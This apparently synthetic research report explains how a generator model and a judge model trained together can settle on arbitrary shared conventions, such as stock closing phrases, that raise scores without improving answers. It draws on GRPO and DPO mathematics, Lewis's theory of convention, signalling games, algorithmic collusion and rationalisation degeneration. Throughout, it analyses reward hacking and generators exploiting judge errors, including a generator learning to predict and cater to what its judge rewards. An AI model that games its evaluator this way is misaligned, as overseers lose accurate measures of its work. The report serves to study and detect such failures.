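# Shared signalling conventions between a generator and a judge trained together

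## The training loop and what counts as a shared convention

Developers improve a language model's answers by scoring them and training the model towards higher scores. In arithmetic or programming, a short program can score answers by checking them against an answer key or running unit tests. Essays, advice and long arguments have no such key, so a second language model often scores them. The model that writes the answers is the generator, also called the actor, policy, solver or prover in the literature. The model that scores them is the judge, also called the verifier, critic, evaluator or reward model.

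The judge usually stays fixed while the generator trains, but some newer systems train both in one loop, which is called co-training. The two can then develop shared conventions. These are patterns, such as a particular word, layout or tone, that the judge rewards even though they don't improve the answer, and that a judge from a different training run would ignore.

Shared conventions are a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing better at what its designers wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), names mutual adaptation of generator and judge as one of three forces behind reward hacking, and argues that the two often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Unlike a convention, which is specific to one generator and judge, such a blind spot could be common to every trained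 judge. Telling the two apart starts with understanding how a score changes a model.

### From a score to an update

Take a prompt *x*. The generator, with weights θ, gives every possible answer *y* a probability π_θ(y|x), and training samples answers from that distribution. The judge returns a number R(x,y) for each. The aim is to raise the average score J(θ), and Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, derive the direction in which the weights should move. For a single prompt it is

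$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

In the policy gradient, the term ∇ log π_θ(y|x) is the direction of change in the weights that makes the answer *y* more likely, and the score sets the size of the step. The judge affects the update only through this score, so a worthless answer gets the same weight as a good answer with the same score. The log-probability is a sum over all the tokens (word fragments) in the answer, so a high score for a correct solution that happens to end in a stock phrase makes the phrase more likely along with the mathematics.

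Many current systems use a variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The generator writes a group of G answers to one prompt, and each score is standardised against the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The result, called the advantage, replaces R in the update. Suppose the judge passes or fails each of eight answers. If it passes only one, that answer has an advantage of about 2.65 and the other seven have about −0.38. If it passes seven, each of the seven has only about 0.38. An odd answer therefore gets a very large push if it is the only one to fool the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) saw this effect in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, where they used GRPO to train a small generator against frozen judges, whose weights did not change. The generator came to exploit a judge's errors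 only on hard prompts, where a wrongly accepted answer had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy ones. Standardisation also means that once every answer in a group contains the same phrase, the phrase no longer separates high scores from low ones, so the formula stops reinforcing the phrase but does not remove it.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred. It raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, with larger steps where the model still ranks the pair wrongly. DPO needs no separate reward model because it uses β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) as the reward, where π_θ is the model being trained, π_ref is the starting model and β is a constant. When a judge supplies the preferences, its errors pass into the generator through them.

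### Four ways to connect the two models

The simplest arrangement is a frozen judge. In the standard pipeline for reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Shen and colleagues describe it, a reward model first learns from people's preferences between answers, then receives no updates while the generator trains. A frozen judge can still become less accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) keeps the judge's weights fixed, compares its verdicts with those of an answer checker, and counts a falling correlation between the two as reward hacking. Since the weights are fixed, the generator must have drifted towards answers that the judge grades inaccurately. The judge in *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) is also frozen, because it starts as an exact copy of the generator but is not updated afterwards.

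A second option is to alternate between updating the generator and updating the judge. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version in which the generator's samples from each round become new training data for the judge, a reward model, mixed with 10% of older data. The generator then trains against the updated reward model. The labels come from a rule that checks the final answer, so the updates keep pushing the judge towards correctness.

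Updating the judge can help a good deal. *Cooper* (2025) compares a static reward model with one that trains alongside the generator. With the static model, the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, while accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 58% to below 52%. With the updated judge, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58.05%. *J-Zero* (2026) re-adapts its judge to the latest generator at every iteration, and the judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a fixed benchmark for reward models, rose from 92.61 to 93.95. This is good evidence against general decay but weaker evidence against a shared convention, because a fixed benchmark may not contain the stock phrase that this generator has learned to use.

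One model can also play both roles, with one set of weights that training updates for writing and for judging. The score then depends on θ as well, and the product rule adds a term to the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[ R_\theta(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big] + \mathbb{E}\big[ \nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y) \big]$$

The added term raises the score of answers that the model already writes, whatever their quality. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how, under shared weights, the reward can rise either because the answers improve or because the judging becomes more lenient, and ordinary optimisation does not favour the former. In its unstabilised runs, scores on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval fell by roughly 19 points over 400 steps. The judge in the failure it describes collapses into approving everything, which is not a convention because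 no particular pattern earns a bonus.

In the remaining arrangement, the judge is a synchronised copy of the generator's current checkpoint. No objective trains it to judge and no gradient passes through its scores, so its standards shift only because the generator's weights shift. *DRACO* (2026) has a self-judge variant in which the policy model replaces GPT-5.4 as the scorer. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also uses this arrangement, with a software-engineering agent comparing pairs of its own attempts that have passed the tests. Every ten steps, the researchers compared 200 of its verdicts with those of an outside model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) stayed mostly around 0.6 to 0.7 and fell somewhat at later checkpoints, while performance on the task kept improving. The early stage of a private standard would produce a slow decline like this, but so would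 pairs becoming harder to tell apart.

### Convention in Lewis's sense

The philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) sets out a notion of convention that needs no agreement between the parties. The term suits this subject better than "collusion", which suggests intent. Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and have several ways to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses the example of two people who want to meet for dinner at either Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they meet and 0 if they do not, and neither cares which restaurant it is. If they have always met at Luigi's, each has a reason to go there tonight because the other will be there.

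Under Lewis's full definition, a regularity R in a group's behaviour in some recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, everyone has roughly the same preferences, and everyone prefers general conformity to R provided that nearly everyone else conforms. There must also be an alternative R′, incompatible with R, that everyone would have preferred to conform to generally if nearly everyone else had conformed to it. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

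Two parts of this description apply to a generator and a judge: the pattern could have been different, and each side keeps it because the other does. The generator writes a particular phrase because it scores well. A co-trained judge keeps scoring the phrase well because, in the answers it trains on, the phrase tends to appear with whatever its objective treats as good. A frozen judge does not fit the description, since it would give any answer the same score without the generator.

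Applying the conditions about expectation and common knowledge to models would require claims about their inner life that are unnecessary here. Philosophers had already loosened these conditions for humans. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore attack the common-knowledge condition, and Tyler Burge argues that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists. His example is an isolated society whose members believe their language is the only one possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, for Burge, the arbitrariness lies in the "logic of the situation" rather than in what people think.

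*Convention for One* (2026) argues that a person can have a convention with herself, which suggests that a model playing both generator and judge might have one too. Andrei Marmor had denied that people can have such conventions, on the grounds that coordination problems arise from ignorance of what the other party does and nobody is ignorant of her own past behaviour. But people do sometimes forget what they did. In one of the paper's examples, Kate takes a pill in the middle of the night and cannot remember in the morning whether she took it, so she starts tipping over the bottle as a signal to herself, though the reverse signal would have worked as well. A model that scores its own answer is often in a similar position, because the scoring call receives the text of the answer but not the computation that produced it. However, Kate at night and Kate in the morning both benefit from an accurate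 signal, as do the sender and receiver in Lewis's signalling game, whereas a generator's reward rises with the score whether or not the score is deserved.

Arbitrariness also comes in degrees. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, and later Cailin O'Connor, measure it partly by how likely a given solution was to emerge. Language models start with strong associations from their earlier training, so a phrase that sounds diligent is more likely to become a signal than a random noun, and several separate pairs might arrive at it.

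### A working definition

Let y+f be the answer *y* with a feature *f* added, such as a closing phrase. For any scorer S, the effect of the feature is the average change in score over many prompts and answers:

$$\Delta_S(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[ S(x,\, y{+}f) - S(x,\, y) \big]$$

A feature *f* that the generator produces is a shared convention with its co-trained judge J if

$$\Delta_J(f) > 0, \qquad \Delta_V(f) = 0, \qquad \Delta_{J'}(f) = 0$$

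Here V is an independent verifier, a check on quality that takes no part in the training loop. J′ is any judge from a separate run, which has the same starting models, data and objective but a different random seed and its own generator. Zero means zero within measurement error.

The requirement on J′ is a measurable version of Lewis's alternative regularity, meaning that the pair could have settled on something else if it had trained from another seed. In practice, requiring Δ_J′(f) to be zero may be too strict. All judges may inherit a slight bias toward a phrase from their starting model, and that bias could grow into a large bonus in only one pair. The informative quantity is then the difference between Δ_J(f) and the average Δ_J′(f).

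The definition does not account for the judge's history. A judge that never changed could have a quirk that no other judge shares, and its numbers would look identical to those of a judge that learned a convention in training. Only a comparison with the same judge before training shows whether the bonus arose in the loop.

### One phrase, four explanations

Suppose a generator training on mathematics problems starts ending its answers with "Checked step by step", and its judge scores those answers higher. The table shows what to expect under each explanation.

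| Explanation | Judge before the loop | Same judge afterwards | Independent verifier | Judges from separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared convention | no bonus | bonus | no change | no bonus |
| Flaw of a frozen judge | bonus | identical bonus | no change | varies |
| Common weakness | usually a bonus | bonus | no change | bonus |
| Real improvement | varies | bonus | higher score | usually a bonus |

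If the phrase is a convention, the judge did not reward it at first. Some early answers containing it happened to score well, so the generator wrote it more often, and the judge's updates then tied it to high scores. Another generator and judge trained together may have settled on "Hence the result." instead, with this phrase earning no extra score.

When the judge is frozen, the bonus is there from the start and the generator only finds it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a real case close to this. An optimiser that rewrites prompts began to wrap every rationale in a rigid preamble full of vocabulary the judge favoured. The preamble had no content, but the scores went up. The optimiser had many errors to exploit, because the judge agreed with human labels only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. It had agreed 80% of the time on the 15 code directories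 its developers used to tune it.

Judges often share a weakness, but it is seldom common to all of them. Lyu and colleagues tested whether judges would accept a lone opening brace, "{", as the correct answer to mathematics problems. One judge accepted it on 63% of problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 69%, and a third on 13%. A fourth, xVerify, accepted each of the study's 14 useless strings on at most 0.4% of problems. A second judge chosen at random might also accept the brace, so agreement between two judges cannot replace an answer key.

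Real improvement is the easiest explanation to test wrongly. Pasting "Checked step by step." onto a finished solution cannot make the solution correct, but a generator that has learned to write the phrase may also have learned to check its work, and so may be right more often. The test should therefore compare answers the generator writes with the habit to answers it writes without it. If those written with the habit match the answer key more often, the judge was rewarding a sign of real work. If deleting the phrase from those same answers then lowers the judge's score, the judge was rewarding the phrase as well as the work, and both explanations are partly true.

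### What kinds of experiment bear on this

The process is easiest to observe in full when small networks learn a task together from scratch, because both sides change and researchers can train many pairs and swap partners between them (cross-play). But the tasks these networks learn are very different from grading essays.

Experiments in which a language model judges itself are closer to practice. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model with four billion parameters judged its own answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The share of answers it passed rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The pass rate did not inflate in a control run that rewarded exact matches with the right answer. This shows that the reward rose without better answers, but not that a shared convention caused the rise. The paper reports that the effect is not confined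 to the self-judge, which counts against a convention private to one pair. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies traits that pass to a student model through a judge's scores. If traits can pass this way, two judges trained from the same starting checkpoint are less independent than their separate training runs suggest.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from frozen judges, so it covers only half of the loop. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation in 12 of their 36 main runs, which used seven judges. Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted each useless string. Those rates then stayed fixed, so training could change only how often the generator wrote each string. Runs like these show a generator finding what a judge already rewards. Testing whether a judge comes to reward what its generator already writes requires experiments in which the judge's weights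 also change. No published experiment yet seems to track both changes in two language models, with judges from separate runs for comparison.

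## How gradient updates create a convention that neither model intends

Lewis's signalling game shows how two learners can come to share a code without agreeing on one. A sender observes one of two equally likely states, 1 or 2, and sends one of two signals, A or B. A receiver, who sees only the signal, chooses act 1 or act 2. Both get a payoff of 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. The signals have no meaning at the start, so a code that uses A for state 1 and B for state 2 works as well as the reverse.

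### Why learners leave uniform play

Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that the sender sends A in state 1 and in state 2. Let *c* and *d* be the probabilities that the receiver chooses act 1 after A and after B. A little algebra gives

$$\text{average payoff} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(a-b)(c-d)$$

The difference *s* = *a* − *b* measures how much the signal depends on the state, and *r* = *c* − *d* measures how much the act depends on the signal. If both players choose at random, *s* and *r* are zero and the pair succeeds half the time. Neither player can improve on this alone, because any change in *s* is multiplied by *r*, which is zero, and vice versa. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

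The equilibrium is unstable under learning. The slope of the payoff in *s* is proportional to *r*, and the slope in *r* is proportional to *s*, so two players who both climb the payoff gradient follow, near uniform play,

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = k\,r, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = k\,s$$

where *k* is the speed of learning. The sum *s* + *r* then grows exponentially while the difference dies away. Suppose the sender happens to send A slightly more often in state 1. The receiver now gains by answering A with act 1, and once it does so more often, the sender gains by sending A in state 1 more often still. A sum that starts slightly above zero leads to the first code, and a sum slightly below zero leads to the reverse. If both quantities start at exactly zero, the luck of the first few rounds supplies the tilt.

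Very crude learners also arrive at a shared code, as Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal*. Their sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The sender draws a ball from the current state's urn to choose its signal. The receiver has one urn for each signal, starting with one ball for each act, and draws from the matching urn to choose its act. Both players then return the balls they drew, and after a success each adds another of the same kind. The success rate tends to 100% with probability 1, and each of the two possible codes emerges with probability 1/2.

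The first success already favours one code. Suppose it occurs when the sender signals A in state 2 and the receiver chooses act 2. In state 2, the probability of success through each signal was 1/4 before that round. Afterwards, it is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, through A and 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6, through B. Using A for state 2 is therefore more than twice as likely as using B to earn the next ball. Later rounds can overturn an early lead, but the proof shows that, on average, play moves away from the babbling equilibria towards whichever code it already favours. If the urns start with unequal contents, the codes are no longer equally likely to emerge.

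*Learning to Signal with Two Kinds of Trial and Error* (Skyrms, 2014) compares urn learning with "probe and adjust", a rule under which a player usually repeats its last choice, occasionally tries another, and keeps whichever brings the higher reward. Players following this rule also reach one of the two codes with probability 1, so the result does not depend on urns.

With more states, a pair can also get stuck with a stable code that isn't much use even to them. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) proves that urn learners may settle on codes in which several states share one signal while another state has several signals. Skyrms reports simulations by Jeffrey Barrett in which this happened in 9.6% of runs with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight.

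Neural networks add a pull towards the partner's existing habits. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, analyse a version in which a speaker describes an object *x* with a message *m* and a listener reconstructs the object. Policy gradient trains the speaker, and ordinary supervised learning trains the listener. The loss that both minimise splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{H(X \mid M)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\, D_{KL}\big(\rho^*(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid m)\big)}_{\text{co-adaptation}}$$

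The ambiguity term is zero when each message identifies a single object, regardless of which message goes with which object. The co-adaptation term is the distance between the listener's interpretation ρ and the best possible interpretation ρ* of this speaker's messages. The listener reduces this distance by learning the speaker's code, and the speaker reduces it by using messages that the listener already interprets correctly. An accident in the listener's early training can therefore shape the code. This pressure on the speaker weakens as ρ approaches ρ*, but by then the pair may already have settled on a code.

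Because the choice of code is arbitrary, pairs that train separately often cannot work together. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game in which two players get a reward only if they pull the same one of ten levers. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine. If each of the nine is equally likely, two players from different pairs match only one time in nine, although both earned full reward in training. They would have done better if both had pulled the 0.9 lever, which stands out because its reward is different.

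### A marker and a bonus

Both players in the signalling game get the same payoff, but a generator and a judge don't necessarily. A model with two variables shows what difference this makes. The model is this report's own illustration and uses invented numbers; it is not a published result.

Suppose the generator sometimes adds a useless marker, such as "Checked step by step", to its answers. It does so with probability *p* = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is now a single number and not the full set of weights. The judge adds a bonus *w* to the score of any answer with the marker, so *w* is the quantity Δ_J(f) in the definition of a shared convention. The marker is independent of the rest of the answer. The average score is therefore a constant plus *pw*, and the slope of *p* with respect to θ is *p*(1 − *p*), so policy gradient gives

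$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \eta\, p(1-p)\, w$$

where η is the generator's learning rate. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much the generator's answers vary. It is largest when half the answers have the marker and vanishes when none or all of them do. Skyrms derives a similar equation for an urn learner choosing between two slot machines. The expected change in the probability of choosing the right-hand machine is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the machines' payout rates.

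What happens next depends on how the judge learns. In the examples below, the marker starts in 1.8% of answers (θ₀ = −4), and the judge's bonus starts at *w*₀ = 0.5.

### Four ways to train the judge

If the judge is frozen, *w* stays at 0.5 and the share of answers containing the marker rises towards 100%, slowly at first. Solving the equation shows that the rise from 1.8% to 10% takes almost four fifths of the time needed to reach 50%. A developer who checks early in training might therefore see little sign of a pattern that will soon appear in most answers.

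Now suppose that the judge trains on true labels, such as verdicts from an answer key, and minimises its squared error. Its score for an answer is a base score *B* plus *w* if the marker is present, leaving aside the part that depends on the answer's quality. If the base score is always fitted to the data, it equals the average label minus *pw*. Since the marker tells the judge nothing about correctness, the only error due to the marker is the bonus itself, and the slope of the loss (half the mean squared error) with respect to *w* is *p*(1 − *p*)*w*. With κ as the judge's learning rate,

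$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\kappa\, p(1-p)\, w$$

The bonus shrinks, but the generator keeps learning from it while it lasts. Dividing one equation by the other removes both time and the variation factor:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dw} = -\frac{\eta}{\kappa} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta^* = \theta_0 + \frac{\eta}{\kappa}\,w_0$$

Here θ* is the value of θ when the bonus reaches zero. If the generator learns ten times as fast as the judge, θ* is 1 and the marker ends up in about 73% of answers. If they learn at the same speed, θ* is −3.5 and the figure is about 3%. Only the product of the initial bonus and the ratio of learning rates matters, so a bonus of 0.05 with a generator that learns 100 times as fast as the judge would also give 73%.

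At this resting point the judge no longer rewards the marker, so the pair has no shared convention in the sense defined earlier. The generator still tends to produce the marker because of earlier training, and nothing in the model reduces this tendency.

A judge can also train on its own earlier verdicts. If it gave those verdicts with its current bonus, its predictions already match the labels, so the error is zero and *w* does not change. If the verdicts come from an older checkpoint, the bonus moves towards its old value instead of zero. Neither kind of label pushes the judge's scores towards the truth. Chance variation in the training data may move the bonus up or down, but on average the marker spreads as it would with a frozen judge.

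The fourth objective rewards the judge for spreading its scores widely. A developer might choose it because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with equal scores. The marker contributes *w*²*p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the scores, so a judge that climbs the gradient of half the variance follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = +\kappa\, p(1-p)\, w$$

The bonus now moves further from zero in whichever direction it started. If *w*₀ is positive, the judge rewards the marker increasingly and the generator writes it more often. If the generator learns ten times as fast as the judge, the bonus has risen from 0.5 to about 1.8 by the time 99.99% of answers have the marker. If *w*₀ is negative, the judge penalises the marker increasingly and the generator stops writing it. A bonus of exactly zero would stay at zero, but any disturbance would grow, as in the signalling game.

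| What the judge trains on | Bonus *w* | Share of answers with the marker, from 1.8% and *w*₀ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen) | Constant | Rises towards 100% |
| True labels | Shrinks towards 0 | About 73% if η/κ = 10, about 3% if η/κ = 1 |
| Its own current verdicts | No systematic change | Rises towards 100% |
| Spread of scores | Grows | Rises towards 100% |

Only the fourth objective makes an existing bonus larger, so it comes closest to producing a shared convention from almost nothing. The initial bonus may come from the judge's earlier training or from chance. Suppose a judge first learns from 1,000 labelled answers, half of them correct, of which 18 contain the marker. By chance, answers with the marker will often be correct 12 percentage points more or less often than answers without it. A judge that fits this sample learns a bonus or a penalty for the marker. Fresh true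 labels would gradually correct the mistake, whereas an objective that rewards spread would enlarge it. Across many runs, some judges would reward the marker and others would penalise it.

### When every answer has the marker

True labels cannot correct a bonus once there are no answers without the marker to compare. Suppose the generator learns 100 times as fast as the judge. The formula puts the resting point at θ* = 46, but the models would not reach it in any realistic time. When 99.99% of answers have the marker, the judge still gives it a bonus of about 0.37. The variation factor is then about 0.0001, which is 2,500 times smaller than when half the answers have the marker, and both models learn correspondingly slowly. Only about one in twenty batches of 512 answers would contain an answer without the marker.

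The judge's scores look accurate at this stage. Nearly every answer gets the bonus of 0.37, but the fitted base score is 0.37 too low as a result, so the two errors cancel. When the judge scores an answer by a person or another model that does not use the marker, it gives that answer 0.37 less than it deserves. Checking the judge's calibration on its own generator's answers would not reveal the problem, even with a perfect answer key.

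### What the model leaves out

A real answer has thousands of features, and the generator produces its wording and reasoning with the same weights. An update that makes the marker more likely may therefore also change how the generator reasons, or make it write similar phrases. If correct answers contain the marker more often, a judge trained on true labels will learn to give it a bonus, which is accurate as long as the correlation lasts. But the generator may then learn to add the marker to wrong answers too, and correcting the judge would require new labels.

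Training also works on samples rather than the averages in the equations. If a marker appears in 1.8% of answers, only about 13.5% of groups of eight answers contain it. If the generator would write the phrase only once in a billion answers, it would probably never appear in training, however large the bonus.

Standardisation in GRPO weakens the link between the size of the bonus and the size of the update. If eight answers would score equally but one contains the marker, that answer gets the same advantage whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.005. A true-label judge that has unlearned 99% of its bonus can therefore still cause a full-sized update to the generator whenever the scores would otherwise tie.

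Many systems also penalise the generator for moving away from its starting model. With a penalty of strength β on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the generator's equation becomes

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \eta\, p(1-p)\,\big[\, w - \beta(\theta - \theta_0) \,\big]$$

With a frozen judge and β = 0.1, the marker settles in 73% of answers rather than all of them. With true labels, it gradually returns to its original frequency as the bonus disappears. But the penalty shrinks with *p*(1 − *p*), like the other terms in the update, so in practice it is weakest when nearly every answer already has the marker.

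If one model plays both roles, the two equations would also need cross terms, whose size and sign are hard to know in advance.

### Simulations of independent learners

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, the economists Condorelli and Furlan (2023) simulate two learners that, like the pair in the marker model, know nothing about each other. The learners play a game that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced in 1982. The sender observes a state, one of six equally spaced numbers from 0 to 1, and sends one of six messages. The receiver then chooses a number. The receiver's payoff is highest when its choice equals the state, but the sender's is highest when that choice exceeds the state by a fixed amount, called the bias. Messages don't change payoffs directly, so a message has an effect only if the receiver has learned to respond to it.

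Each algorithm keeps a table of the estimated value of each choice in each situation. It mostly makes the choice with the highest estimate, tries others less and less often, and updates the table with its own payoffs. It stores no record of past rounds and has no model of the other player. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias, and all of them settled. Most settled on an equilibrium, in which neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone. In the exceptions, the average loss was at most about 0.00085.

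The messages carried a lot of information when the bias was small and less as it grew. Above a bias of 0.3, they carry none in the only equilibrium. The codes were also arbitrary, so Condorelli and Furlan had to renumber the messages in each run, with lower numbers standing for lower states, before they could compare runs.

A generator resembles a sender with a very large bias, because its reward rises with the score however bad the answer is. A judge trained on true labels resembles the receiver, because its objective rewards only accuracy. When players' interests differ this much, their communication ends in babbling, much as the bonus in the marker model falls to zero under true labels. A convention can last only if the judge's objective does not penalise it, or if the judge no longer receives the answers that would expose it.

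One simulation, in which low states were more common than high ones, was an exception. The receiver ended up with a lower payoff than if it had ignored the messages, while the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation, though they suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good choices. The result resembles a judge that keeps rewarding a useless marker even though this lowers its own payoff, but because the cause is unknown, it is weak evidence that such a judge is likely.

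Random exploration can also change a code that works. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026), a theoretical study of similar learners, considers a sender that starts by reporting every state truthfully. The sender sometimes sends a random message, so a report of a very low state may have come from another state. The receiver allows for this, and the sender can then gain by reporting a more extreme state than the real one. As a result, several extreme states come to share a message. In the simulations, the starting point made little difference to welfare. Median normalised welfare was 0.986 for pairs that began by babbling and 0.995 for pairs that began with full honesty.

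Pricing algorithms can even maintain a pattern when each would earn more by abandoning it. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyses two firms that each choose a price of 0.5 or 2. Customers buy from the cheaper firm, and the firms share the market if prices are equal. Each firm earns 1 if both charge 2 and 0.625 if both charge 0.5. If only one charges 0.5, it earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing. Each firm therefore earns more by charging 0.5, whatever its rival charges.

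Algorithms that update only their estimate for the price they have just charged can still end up charging 2. Suppose both are charging 2 and one finds that the lower price earns 1.25. It switches, the other soon follows, and their estimates for the lower price fall towards 0.625. Their estimates for the higher price remain near 1, left over from when both charged it. Both therefore return to 2 at about the same time, and neither learns that charging 2 alone would earn it nothing. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling, and write that it "does not require deliberate intent to collude".

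More exploration would break the pattern, but it may take a lot. Banchio and Mantegazza also study a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players can pay into a shared pot that grows by a factor of 1.8. If the algorithms start with equal estimates, they must choose at random about 70% of the time to be certain of learning that keeping the money is better. Researchers usually set this rate at 10% or lower. Updating the estimates for all actions equally fast would also break the pattern. If each firm works out in every round what the price it didn't choose would have earned, both learn to charge 0.5.

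A judge whose generator puts the marker in every answer has a similar problem to the firms, because its estimate of the marker's value is outdated and it has almost no observations that would correct it. But both firms earn more by colluding, whereas a judge trained on true labels gains nothing from overvaluing the marker, so its error persists only because the evidence against it is missing.

### Learning without intent

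The generator's update in the marker model equals the covariance between the presence of the marker and the score. It is nonzero only if the generator sometimes writes the marker and sometimes omits it, and the average score differs between the two cases. The reason for the difference does not affect the update, so the generator needs no representation of the judge and no aim of deceiving it. The judge likewise needs only its own loss and a set of answers in which the marker varies.

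In the theory of signalling games, a convention can form without any player intending it. Hu and colleagues point out that players may be unaware that they are coordinating, or even that they are in a communication game. Skyrms studies such limited learners because theories of highly rational players assume common knowledge of the situation, which players could hardly get without already having some way to communicate. Signalling must therefore be able to start among players who do not understand the game.

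The existence of a convention is not evidence of intent, because gradient updates produce one with or without it. The generator may still intend something when it writes the marker, but showing that it does would require evidence that it represents what the judge rewards and writes the marker for that reason.

An experimenter could look for this by changing what the generator knows without changing its rewards, for example by telling it that today's judge dislikes the phrase "Checked step by step". A fixed habit would continue until new rewards trained it away, whereas a generator that acts on its knowledge of the judge would drop the phrase at once. The generator might also drop the phrase because it reads the statement as a request, so the experiment also needs a control in which the statement describes a judge that will not score the answer. If the generator drops the phrase in both cases,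 it is probably following a hint about style.

The generator's written reasoning is another source of evidence. A remark that the judge favours a certain phrase would be suggestive, but a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. The evidence would be stronger if deleting or reversing the remark changed how often the phrase appeared. Researchers could also look in the network for a representation of the judge's preference and alter it. If this made the phrase appear or disappear while the rest of the writing stayed the same, the representation would be one of the causes of the phrase's use.

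Timing can also help identify why a phrase spread. In the marker model, a phrase spreads only after it appears by chance and earns a reward. If a phrase went from almost never appearing to almost always appearing after the generator read a description of the judge, with no gradient update in between, it would need a different explanation.

A capable generator could learn that its habit appeals to the judge. Its training data included a lot of text about graders and what they like, and thousands of updates may link the habit to that knowledge. The gradient does not distinguish between a fixed habit and a computation that predicts the judge's preferences, as long as both produce the same phrase on the training prompts.

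In some settings, training would favour the prediction. Suppose two judges take turns, and one adds 0.5 to the score for the marker while the other subtracts 0.5. Suppose also that the prompt contains clues about which judge is scoring. A generator that always writes the marker gains nothing on average, but one that writes it only for the first judge gains an average of 0.25 per answer. The updates would therefore strengthen any part of the network that helps to identify the judge. With a single judge whose scoring never changes, this pressure is absent because a simple habit scores just as well.

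A convention can therefore begin as an accident of training and later become something the generator represents and uses. Tests on the finished model cannot show whether this happened or whether the model worked out the judge's taste first. To find out, an experimenter would have to repeat the test with altered descriptions of the judge at checkpoints throughout training, starting before the phrase became common.

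## Experiments in which two models trained together developed a code

Neural networks have developed private codes while training together, most clearly in selective rationalisation, a technique meant to explain the decisions of text classifiers. One network, the selector, picks a few words from a text. A second, the predictor, assigns the text a label using only those words. The chosen words, called the rationale, are supposed to show why the text has its label.

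Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola proposed this design in 2016. As *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes it, the selector gives each word a probability of belonging to the rationale, and training samples a selection from those probabilities. The predictor learns to name the correct label, and the selector learns to make choices that help it do so. Both therefore climb the same objective:

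$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x_s) - \lambda\, R(s)\big]$$

Here *s* is the selection, *x_s* is the text with everything outside the selection hidden, *q* is the probability the predictor gives to the true label *y*, and *R* is a penalty that keeps the selection short. The selector corresponds to the generator and the predictor to the judge, and training changes the weights of both.

### A comma for one class and a full stop for the other

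Suppose the texts are reviews, half of them positive. Early in training the selector chooses almost at random, but by chance it picks commas slightly more often from negative reviews and full stops slightly more often from positive ones. The predictor learns that a comma suggests a negative label. The selector then gets more reward by picking a comma whenever a review is negative, which makes the comma a better clue, and the predictor relies on it more. In the end the selector shows a single comma for every negative review and a single full stop for every positive one, and the predictor is nearly always right.

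The selector can do this only if it has already inferred the label from the full text, so the network that was supposed to gather evidence is now doing the classification. The rationale is short and predicts the label perfectly, but a reader learns nothing about the review from it. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, call this failure degeneration. They also describe a version that doesn't rely on punctuation, in which the selector picks the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other.

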